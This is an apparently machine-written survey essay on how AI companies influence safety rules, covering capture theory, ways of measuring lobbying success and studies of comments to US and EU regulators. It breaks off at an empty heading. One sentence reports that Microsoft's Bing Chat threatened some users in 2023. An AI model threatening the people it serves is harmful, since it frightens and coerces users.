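# Industry Access and the Content of AI Safety Rules: Evidence from Comments, Meetings, Careers and Drafts

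## How AI safety rules are written and what counts as influence

AI safety rules are requirements that governments and other bodies set for companies that build artificial intelligence, to prevent harm. A rule might require a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious accidents. The companies that must follow these rules also help write them. They answer public consultations, meet officials in private and send employees to technical committees, and some of their staff used to work for the government bodies that now regulate them. Officials mostly want this help, because the companies know things about their own systems that nobody else knows. The worry is that it also lets the companies weaken the rules.

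Whether companies influence AI safety rules is a question about cause and effect. A rule can be close to what a company asked for because the company persuaded the officials, or because the officials already agreed. Telling those cases apart is hard, and harder still without knowing what kinds of rule there are and who drafts each one.

### The forms a rule takes

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example in this field. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each drew up amendments, and the three institutions then settled the final version in closed negotiations called trilogues. Companies can lobby at every step. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described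 two attempts to weaken the Act. One was a broad exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. The other was a higher compute threshold, which would let developers use more computing power to train a model before it counted as advanced.

Legislatures leave much of the detail to government agencies. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* cites estimates that agencies now write more than 90 percent of legally binding federal policy in the United States. Under the usual US procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The public file of this process is called the docket. Tai (2019) separates industry's formal channels to regulators, such as advisory committees, comments and testimony at hearings, from informal ones such as personal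 meetings and social gatherings. Contact often begins before the proposal appears and can continue after the final rule, because a company may sue or petition the agency to reconsider.

The EU also uses two forms of rule that sit between law and advice. A code of practice spells out how a company can meet a general legal duty, and companies may decline to sign it. The EU published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies take part by commenting on successive drafts and attending workshops. A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to be compliant. Companies have a more direct role in standards, because their employees can sit on the committees that write them.

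Voluntary commitments have the least legal force, and companies have the most control over them. In 2023, the White House announced commitments by AI companies, and the developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable its models become. Such promises can still shape law. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that these announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer among them suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law because it then avoids new compliance costs while its competitors have to catch up.

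These forms depend on one another. A statute may require "adequate" testing but leave the definition of "adequate" to a code or a standard. A company that lost the argument in parliament can then try again in a committee that few journalists follow.

### Access, influence and capture

Access is direct contact with the officials who write a rule, such as a meeting, a workshop or a committee seat. Influence is a change in a rule that would not have happened without a given actor's efforts. Regulatory capture is narrower than either, and occurs when an industry consistently steers regulation towards its own interests and against the public interest.

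It is easy to mistake evidence of access for evidence that companies changed a rule or made it worse. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023. That figure reflects the effort companies put into gaining access, not whether any text changed. If some text did change, the change may have been an improvement. For example, a company engineer who points out that a proposed test measures nothing useful can influence the rule for the better.

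The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, he held that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He also proposed inferring that a rule's makers intended to benefit whoever gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this inference because any regulation redistributes money, so a search for winners will always find some.

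Their own definition requires that regulation turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive a test with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
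- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes therefore proves little by itself. Suppose a government requires a licence to train the largest AI models, and the biggest developers are pleased because licences burden their smaller rivals. If officials chose licences for safety reasons and the developers had no hand in it, the developers were lucky and the government was not captured. Carpenter and Moss list drift within the bureaucracy, coincidence and mistakes as other ways an industry can benefit. Evidence of motive does not prove capture either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early US regulator, in place because it would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter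 and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have long quoted as evidence of capture, shows that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

The bar is very high, and they admit that it may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the now defunct US airline regulator, comes closest to meeting their standard but falls short on the third part. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor who discussed the definition with Carpenter on a panel that The Regulatory Review covered, uses a looser one, under which an agency is captured when it consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour. Private persuasion leaves few records, so a test that requires proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture. Shapiro's test will count an agency as captured even if it merely agrees with the industry on the merits.

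Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and under strong capture it would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They add corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less demanding than the law or the public interest requires. This is the kind most people have in mind with AI. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

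All of these definitions need some notion of the public interest. Engstrom (2013) stresses how awkward that is, because any claim of capture then rests on a difficult counterfactual about what policy would have served that interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests asking instead whether an agency has departed from the aims of the statutes that the legislature has passed. That can work for a code or a standard under the AI Act, which states its aims, but it is of little use where no statute exists yet. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, innovation in three and competitiveness in two. A rule that looks captured to someone who cares only about harm may look well balanced to someone who also cares about innovation and competitiveness.

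### Why officials need the companies, and what can follow

Regulators need to know how developers train and test their models to write sensible testing requirements, and the companies hold most of that knowledge. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that until about 2020 developers generally released the code and methods behind leading systems, but have since become selective about what they release. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it.

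So officials ask the companies, and the information they get is mixed. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study recalled a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with a background in fighting cybercrime. These former officials gave the committee expertise, but also made points that suited their employer.

This kind of dependence can turn into control. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes "information capture", in which a party gains control over a rule by supplying more information, or more technical information, than officials and rivals can process. The problem starts with US administrative law, which requires agencies to consider everything people submit. Appeal courts often cap the length of a brief, but the law doesn't limit how much people may submit to an agency, and the work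 of reading it falls entirely on the agency. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure" and adds that court rulings make the problem worse by encouraging parties to file too much rather than too little.

Every technical annex takes time and expertise to answer. A large company can pay for that, but a group that lives on donations often cannot. Such a group also struggles to interest its donors in the details, so it drops out, sometimes halfway through the process. The agency then faces one well-informed side, which can also make a credible threat to sue. Staff do not give way on every point, but Wagner thinks the lopsided pressure probably affects at least some of the choices in the final rule. This doesn't require anyone to take a bribe or hope for a job. It works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and it can work when the dominant party has no plan to manipulate anyone.

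Wagner built the argument on US pollution rules, which were vulnerable because technical questions dominate them. The same is true of AI rules, but only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised information overload, citing the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In nine interviews, experts raised the opposite problem, that companies withhold information or release it selectively. Wagner also counts secrecy as an information cost, so the theory can account for this. But the two problems need different remedies, since a page limit on comments would not make a company describe its training data.

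### Two catalogues of mechanisms

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly about the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry might exert influence, then asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which industry money and computing resources shape research, came up in 10, and information management in 9. Media capture and the social and intellectual status of technology executives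 each came up in 7.

Fifteen out of 17 is a strong sign of what people close to AI policy suspect, but it does not measure how often influence succeeds. The experts were responding to a list, and the sample was small and not random. The researchers supported the answers with press reports and other public material, but did not trace any rule from draft to final text. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

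The other catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), sorts the mechanisms of capture into 27 types, ranging from lobbying and political donations to ethics washing and retaliation against whistleblowers, and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around four events: the AI Act trilogues and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team took the other 25 from a pool that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and chose that pool because it dealt with capture. The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, gives the impression that all 100 came from coverage of the four events.

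Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the shared articles and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates, appears in 24 percent and 5 percent. Both batches cover the same few years of AI policy, so the figures must depend heavily on who picked the articles and on what reporters find out. A news agency will report that a former minister has joined an AI company, but it cannot report a phone call it never heard about, and it has little reason to cover lobbying that failed. Without a count of those failures, researchers cannot calculate how often lobbying succeeds.

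Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences until they agreed or dropped the label. Some of the 27 types have little to do with the content of new rules. One of the largest categories covers companies that break or stretch existing privacy, copyright or antitrust law. Another type, "government adopting industry framing", could describe officials who were persuaded by industry or officials who already agreed with it. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show causal effects on regulation and offer the catalogue as a source of hypotheses, which seems the right use for it.

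### How researchers measure influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three approaches and found shortcomings in all of them. Process-tracing reconstructs a single decision step by step from documents and interviews. It comes closest to showing what caused a decision, but it is slow, so it covers few cases. Reputation surveys ask lobbyists, officials or outside experts who had influence. They can pick up undocumented private dealings, but they measure a reputation for influence, which lobbyists may have reason to exaggerate to clients and play down in public.

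The third approach, preference attainment, measures how much closer a rule moved to what an actor asked for. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, describes the field as having converged on this method. Suppose a rule's strictness is scored from 0 to 100 and the draft scores 70. A firm wants 30, a campaign group wants 90, and the final rule scores 55. The firm's distance from its goal fell from 40 points to 25, a gain of 15. The group's distance from its goal rose from 20 points to 35, a loss of 15.

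These are measures of success, which a firm can have without influence. If a foreign government threatened trade measures over the draft, and officials cut it to 55 for that reason without opening the firm's letters, the firm would still score 15 despite having had no influence.

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose that if the talks had collapsed there would have been no rule at all, a strictness of 0. Measured from there, the firm went from 30 points away to 25 and gained only 5, while the group went from 90 points away to 35 and gained 55. The group now wins by a wide margin, although the firm wins on the other measure with the same final text. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that findings about lobbying success differ according to whether they take account of the "reversion point", the outcome if nothing passes. *Interest group success in the European Union*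 (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) concluded from the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors that business does less well overall than citizen groups in EU law-making. Business could lose by that measure and still have made many texts less strict than they would otherwise have been.

Influence that keeps a text unchanged is even harder to see. Egerod and Junk explain that many theories of lobbying treat it as a contest in which one side gains at the other's expense. If the campaign group pushes hard for 90 and the firm pushes back just as hard, the rule stays at 70 and both score zero. The method also takes stated demands at face value. If a firm asks for 30 hoping to get 55, and gets 55, it has everything it wanted, but its score suggests that it got less than half.

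Text-reuse software compares each submission with the draft and the final rule and flags wording that appears in the submission and the final rule but not in the draft. This method doesn't require placing anyone on a scale, and anyone can check a match. But a match may only mean that the submission and the rule both copied from the same earlier document, and the method misses cases where an official adopts an idea in different words. It also misses deletions, which may be the most valuable changes a company can obtain, because a deleted clause leaves no wording in the final rule to match.

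### What the measures miss

Officials and companies often want the same thing, which makes agreement hard to tell apart from influence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, arguing that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues quote much the same argument from several members of Congress, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and an article by seventeen researchers. The veto matched what an investor in AI companies wanted, but also what a number of other people thought. Five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that their article did not list, so it is unclear how many of these views were independent.

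A related problem is that officials choose which companies to meet. They see companies that are large or well informed, and probably those they already agree with. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall note that groups can influence policy-makers more easily when the policy-makers are already well disposed towards them. If companies that had meetings do better than companies that had none, the meetings may have worked, or officials may have invited the companies whose views they were going to adopt anyway.

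Most measures also start from the first published draft, though much of the influence may come earlier. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the earliest stage is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they used their accounts of what AI is and will do to argue for particular kinds of governance before any draft existed. In the worked example, if companies had already persuaded officials to move from 85 to 70 before publication, the firm's score of 15 would miss half of industry's 30-point gain.

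Finally, officials anticipate objections. An agency that expects a lawsuit may soften a rule in advance, so the company's power changes the text without leaving a meeting to log or a comment to match. Anticipation can also inflate measured influence. Officials who want a rule that scores 55 may publish a draft that scores 70 so that they have something to concede, and the firm then gets credit for the 15-point drop. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what officials intended before they published anything, which they seldom put on record.

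## Studies of public comments across all policy fields

Written comments leave a better record than any other form of industry access. For a US rule, a researcher can compare what each party asked for with what the agency did. Many of the dockets on AI have not led to a regulation yet, but agencies have finished thousands of rules on pollution, aviation, medicine and finance, and researchers have studied the comments on them for about three decades. These researchers agree that rules often change after the comment period, but disagree about how much of that change the comments caused and whether business influences it more than other commenters do.

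### Who gains in the United States

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) was an early study of whose comments agencies act on. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Golden's study and a 2002 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, both found little evidence that taking part gave industry disproportionate influence.

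*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) reached the opposite conclusion from more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, dating from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, that other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it made up a larger share of commenters. This fits Wagner's account of information capture, but it could also arise because few people outside the affected industry have a view on some rules. For example, a rule on the inspection of freight wagons will draw comments almost entirely from railways, and the agency disappoints nobody by agreeing with them.

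Attention from Congress also seems to limit what interest groups can get. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this in a study of forty rules and 1,444 comments. Groups with few resources generally do badly. Judge-Lord, in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that tribal governments and community groups from the places most exposed to pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they sought.

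Business might do better partly because it can supply the information officials say they want. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Written threats seem to play a smaller part, though a large bank hardly needs to state that it could sue. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports that Libgober and Rashin hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress.

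### How often the text changes

*When Will They Listen?*, a study from the free-market Mercatus Center, found that US agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis received much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to a change in policy.

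Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) found the same gap on a larger scale, in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to legal self-defence, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant comments. Agencies therefore respond carefully to the people most able to sue, but keep their policy. This weakens any study that counts mentions in the final rule as a sign of influence.

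The remaining third of citations came with a change, but the agency might have made it anyway. Agencies revise their drafts for many reasons, and estimating how much they would have changed without the comments requires a comparison with provisions that drew few. Fan and Yao made that comparison for EPA rules issued between 2010 and 2022. They used software and a language model to split proposed rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they addressed. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of all the others.

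About half of the obligations that drew little or no comment also changed. The 17.5-point gap shrinks when obligations are compared within a single rulemaking. In that comparison, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily commented obligations, but the confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes no effect. Contentious rules probably attract more comments and get rewritten more. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of obligations that someone opposed and 68.3 percent of those that someone supported. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

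That last result is weaker than it looks because the sample underrepresents comments submitted as attachments. Nearly 57 percent of the EPA comments in Fan and Yao's full collection consist only of an attachment, often a PDF from an organisation. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, and the other 68,441 comments in their sample were typed into the web form. Some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may be discussed in long industry PDFs missing from the sample.

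Fan and Yao also examined 116 heavily commented obligations that the EPA altered. Organisations had supplied most of the comments on 87 percent of the obligations where the EPA only polished the wording, but on 57 percent of those where it changed the substance. This may mean that organisations mostly get clarifications, which would match the Mercatus Center's finding. But the label "organisation" is a guess based on each comment's title, and the gap may again reflect differences between rulemakings. Their audit also showed that text-similarity software cannot reliably tell cosmetic edits from substantive ones, which matters for safety rules because replacing "and" with "or" can remove a test.

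### Mass comment campaigns

Some dockets contain millions of comments because a campaign group or industry coalition wrote a template for its supporters to send in. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2022) examines how agencies respond to these campaigns. Tran and colleagues cite it for the finding that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

The campaigns may still work indirectly. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* identifies coalitions of commenters by text analysis and codes by hand whether each got the outcome it wanted. The *Conclusion* to the same work argues that pressure campaigns most likely act by attracting members of Congress. Large campaigns and congressional involvement go together, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side are more likely to win. Judge-Lord allows that a prominent issue could produce both the campaign and the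 congressional interest. Either way, the number of comments on each side of a docket is weak evidence of who will prevail.

### Tracing comments into the final rule

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to follow comments into rules. The dataset, released in November 2026, covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments so that campaigns would not swamp the rest.

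Language models extracted the individual commands from each proposed and final rule, split the comments into separate claims, and paired claims with the provisions they concerned. For provisions that the agency had modified or added, a model then labeled each pair "directly taken up" if the commenter's wording went into the rule, "responsive" if the agency acted on the substance in its own words, "topic only" if the claim and the provision shared only a subject, or "opposed" if the agency rejected the suggestion.

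| Provision in the final rule | Directly taken up | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Modified from the proposal | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Newly added | 26% | 32% |

These percentages are high, and Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect rules. But the percentages exclude comments on provisions that the agency left unchanged, so the share of all comments that find their way into a rule must be lower. They also exclude dropped provisions. In the 6,954 rulemakings where the researchers could match the proposal with the final rule, agencies kept about 80,000 provisions unchanged, modified about 12,500, dropped about 70,000 and added about 72,000.

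Some of the overlap between comments and new provisions probably comes from how the software selects pairs. It matches a comment with a new provision because the two resemble each other, and a model then judges whether the resemblance is close. As with text-reuse software, a match may also reflect a shared source.

To check the labels, people reviewed 70 cases without knowing how the model had labelled them. The model had labelled 51 of these as direct uptake, and the other 19 were distractors. The reviewers confirmed 80 percent of the uptake labels as language taken from the comment, or 86 percent if close paraphrases count. If one label in five is wrong throughout the dataset, direct uptake falls from 10.8 to about 9 percent for modified provisions and from 26 to about 21 percent for new ones, before adding any cases the model missed. Seventy cases is a small sample for a dataset of this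 size. The pairing step was tested more thoroughly. In its 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the FCC unusually cited comments by their identification numbers, and the software found 88 percent of about 1,200 known matches. It did much worse at some other agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where there were few confirmed matches to test it on.

The most persuasive evidence in DOCKET comes from the agencies' own replies. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. The commenter's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time when the agency said it agreed, and 2.6 percent of the time when it disagreed. The 36 percent rate of full or partial agreement is close to Love's finding that about a third of citations came with a change, though the two studies measure different things.

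Spangher and colleagues also sorted claims by type of concern, and took the result as support for Wagner. Industry framed 63 percent of its claims in terms of economic costs and benefits, which agencies must weigh, and law firms framed 67 percent in terms of law. Individuals' claims were spread across many concerns, from pollution to fairness. This shows that industry and its lawyers frame most of their claims in terms that agencies have to address, but not that they control what agencies decide. The Mercatus Center's result suggests they don't, since legal objections received the longest replies but seldom changed the policy.

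### Whether business wins in the European Union

European researchers have also disagreed about business influence, but their disagreement is easier to explain. The European Commission often publishes a preliminary document, such as a green paper, and invites responses before it adopts a formal proposal. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, used those responses to study 56 legislative initiatives and 2,696 companies and associations. A program called Wordfish placed each text on a scale according to how often it used particular words. A group counted as successful if the formal proposal, or later the adopted law, was closer to its position than the preliminary document had been.

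Companies, trade and professional associations, and groups that campaign for a cause did about equally well. Success depended on the coalition, meaning everyone who wanted to move the text in the same direction, whether or not they worked together. For each percentage point that a coalition gained in its share of the information supplied, its members' odds of success rose by 2.2 percent when measured up to the Commission's proposal, and by 1.8 percent when measured up to the final law. A coalition that supplied 60 percent of the information instead of 40 percent would therefore have odds about 55 percent higher at the proposal stage. The length of a group's own submission made no significant difference. Klüver measured information by word count, which is crude because a padded submission counts for more than a short one containing a decisive fact.

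Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, finds that US agencies change rules after comments from interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A large AI developer that comments alone might therefore have less influence than one whose customers and suppliers also comment.

The contrary finding by Dür and colleagues, that business does less well than citizen groups, rests on 95 interviews with Commission officials about 112 disputed issues in 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. For each issue, the officials used a scale from 0 to 100 to place the positions of every prominent lobbyist and the EU institutions, the final law, and the reversion point, where policy would have stood if the proposal had failed. Measured against the reversion point, 65 percent of citizen groups won and 12 percent lost, while 39 percent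 of business actors won and 44 percent lost. On limits for tyre noise, for example, car and tyre makers wanted no change and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger-car tyres. The law moved about three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position.

The main reason is that business was usually defending the status quo. Most of the proposals added regulation, and 36 percent of business actors wanted exactly what would have happened without a law. On this measure, those actors could at best avoid a loss. Business still did worse when Dür and colleagues left them out, so they don't account for the whole effect. In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall argue that business lobbying is so visible in Brussels because companies are trying to limit their losses.

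Which side appears to gain more can depend on the baseline, as in the invented example in the previous section. In the data from Dür and colleagues, the median reversion point, meaning the result if the EU did nothing, was 0. Business wanted 27, the Commission 70 and citizen groups 100, and the outcome was 50. Compared with the reversion point, the outcome was 4 points closer to what business wanted and 50 points closer to what citizen groups wanted. Compared with the Commission's position, it was 20 points closer for business and 20 points further away for citizen groups. Both comparisons are accurate, although the figures are medians and don't describe a real case.

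The Commission's position is the more useful baseline for judging whether industry weakens rules, because it is closer to what the law might have said without opposition. But using it doesn't show that business caused the drop from 70 to 50. The Council, which represents national governments, had a median position of 38 and could have caused the drop by itself. Dür and colleagues accept that bargaining between the institutions might have produced the same laws without any lobbying.

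Klüver measured change from the preliminary document, a third baseline, which may be one reason she found no difference between types of group. Her yes-or-no score also treats small and large gains alike, but that cannot fully explain her result, since Dür and colleagues also used a simple win-or-lose score and still found that business did worse.

The samples also differ. Dür and colleagues mostly chose proposals that at least two of five leading newspapers or news services had mentioned. Klüver set no such condition, and she left out the EU's chemicals law, REACH, one of the most contested laws of the period, because more than 6,000 groups had responded. In the study by Dür and colleagues, business did worse on contested issues, with an average score of -8.65 where interest groups were sharply divided and +9.57 where they were not. Business also did much better when the European Parliament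 had only a consultative role. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, the average business score was +7.74. A sample of quiet, technical proposals should therefore make business look more successful than a sample of famous disputes.

The technical documents written under an AI statute seldom get the headlines that the statute does. If the pattern from 2008 to 2010 holds for AI, companies have more to gain from shaping those documents than from shaping the statute.

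### What comment studies miss

If companies persuade officials not to regulate at all, every study described here will miss it, because a rule that nobody proposes has no docket. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that business may be good at keeping issues off the agenda, in which case their results would capture only a struggle over "the last chips on the table". They add that business often flatly opposed the Commission's proposals, which suggests that other interests also shape the agenda. But they could study only proposals that the Commission had made, so any attempt to keep those subjects off the agenda had already failed.

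Regulators can also settle the main questions while drafting, before the comment period opens. Klüver's measurements begin with the preliminary document, which she notes groups may already have influenced. In a US docket, a company that won its point before the proposal was published will appear only as a supporter of the proposal.

Some rules now skip the comment stage. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has curtailed public participation in "broad and novel ways" to deregulate quickly. Researchers therefore have no comments from which to learn who asked for those changes.

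The largest gap in comment studies is private requests. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews many US rules before they appear, and outside parties can ask to meet its staff. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65 percent of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. It also reports that rules discussed in a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change. The Center favours stronger regulation, and controversial rules probably attract both meetings and changes, so the 29 percent figure does not measure the meetings' effect. But researchers who study only comments would attribute a change won in a meeting to any comment that asked for the same thing, and would miss the change if the company asked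 for it only in the meeting.

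## Studies of public comments on AI rules

Comments on AI are harder to study than comments on pollution or finance, because many US dockets on AI contain requests for information, in which an agency asks questions before proposing a rule. Researchers can describe what companies and others submitted, but they often have no final rule to compare it with. The EU, however, has a finished law, the AI Act, and three studies start from the consultation the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the law.

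### The evidence commenters supply in the United States

Tran and colleagues studied the sources that commenters cite when they write to US agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "open model weights", and selected 40 dockets from ten agencies. They included only dockets that had led to a published response, such as guidance or a report, so the sample excludes requests that an agency dropped.

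The researchers analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments in the dockets. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggests that such comments seldom contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and nearly all the others were form letters. The researchers also removed duplicates, unreadable files and appended reports. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of citations, but they limit the results to organisations and the minority of individuals who wrote at length.

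A language model then extracted each citation along with the sentence it supported. To check the results, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 90 percent of the citing sentences they had marked, and 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. It did slightly worse on links and footnotes. The final set contained 26,540 citations: 14,403 to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government documents and 1,678 to legal sources.

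Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would favour whoever writes most. Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare commenters as if they had all written the same amount. In their data, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations. The regression also accounts for some dockets attracting more citations than others and for organisations that comment repeatedly.

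| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Businesses also relied more on websites, a category that includes news stories and company blog posts. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at 2.3 times that rate. Since these associations mostly speak for industry, Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies state their views and their associations supply the legal arguments. If companies do this, their comments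 will look poorly documented when read alone.

### Commenters who cite themselves

Tran and colleagues had reason to expect companies to rely on their own evidence, because earlier public health research had found that food companies responding to international consultations cited themselves more often than other respondents did. In the AI dockets, about half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, but no difference between types of commenter remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

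Thirty-eight commenters, 5 percent of the 779 in this part of the analysis, made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64 percent) were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The share was 49 percent for civil society groups and 38.5 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues call this result exploratory, and 117 citations is a small sample. The difference may also reflect publishing habits more than quality, since AI researchers of all kinds routinely post preprints. Across all commenters, preprints made up 41.9 percent of the research cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter once the model allowed for comment length and repeat commenters.

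Tran and colleagues found that 40.3 percent of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. These figures do not support the statement in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research.

### What citation counts say about capture

If companies were using comments for information capture, we would expect their comments to contain a lot of technical material. Tran and colleagues found that companies cite less than other organisations, and they conclude that there is little support for seeing comments alone as a means to information capture. They think the risk lies with the few organisations, of several types, that repeatedly introduce their own evidence. They add that citing so little is inconsistent with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

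This is useful evidence about comments, but weaker evidence against capture than it appears. Wagner was concerned about volume, which the regression removes from the comparison by holding length constant. If companies had submitted far more pages than everyone else, officials would have had far more industry material to read, even if each page had few footnotes. The raw totals partly address this concern, since businesses cited 748 research works and trade associations 443, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities. But these totals count only cited research, and comments can contain many pages of technical claims without references.

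Citation counts also leave out what a developer knows about its own systems but has not published. If a company writes, without giving a source, that a proposed safety test would delay every release by six months, officials may take the claim seriously because they cannot check it, but a citation count would record no evidence from the company.

The counts also do not measure influence. An agency might follow a two-page letter from a company it often meets and set aside a university's comment with forty references. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for influence. Their analysis pools the agencies, so it cannot show whether industry fared better with, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) than with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that asked for comments on open model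 weights in 2024.

The "honest broker" label in Tran and colleagues' title also deserves some caution. The term comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who used it for experts who widen a decision-maker's options, as opposed to advocates, who narrow them. Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because these groups cite every kind of source. But they did not examine how commenters used their citations, and a campaign group can cite statutes, journal articles and news reports that all favour the same option.

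### What business wanted from the EU's AI Act

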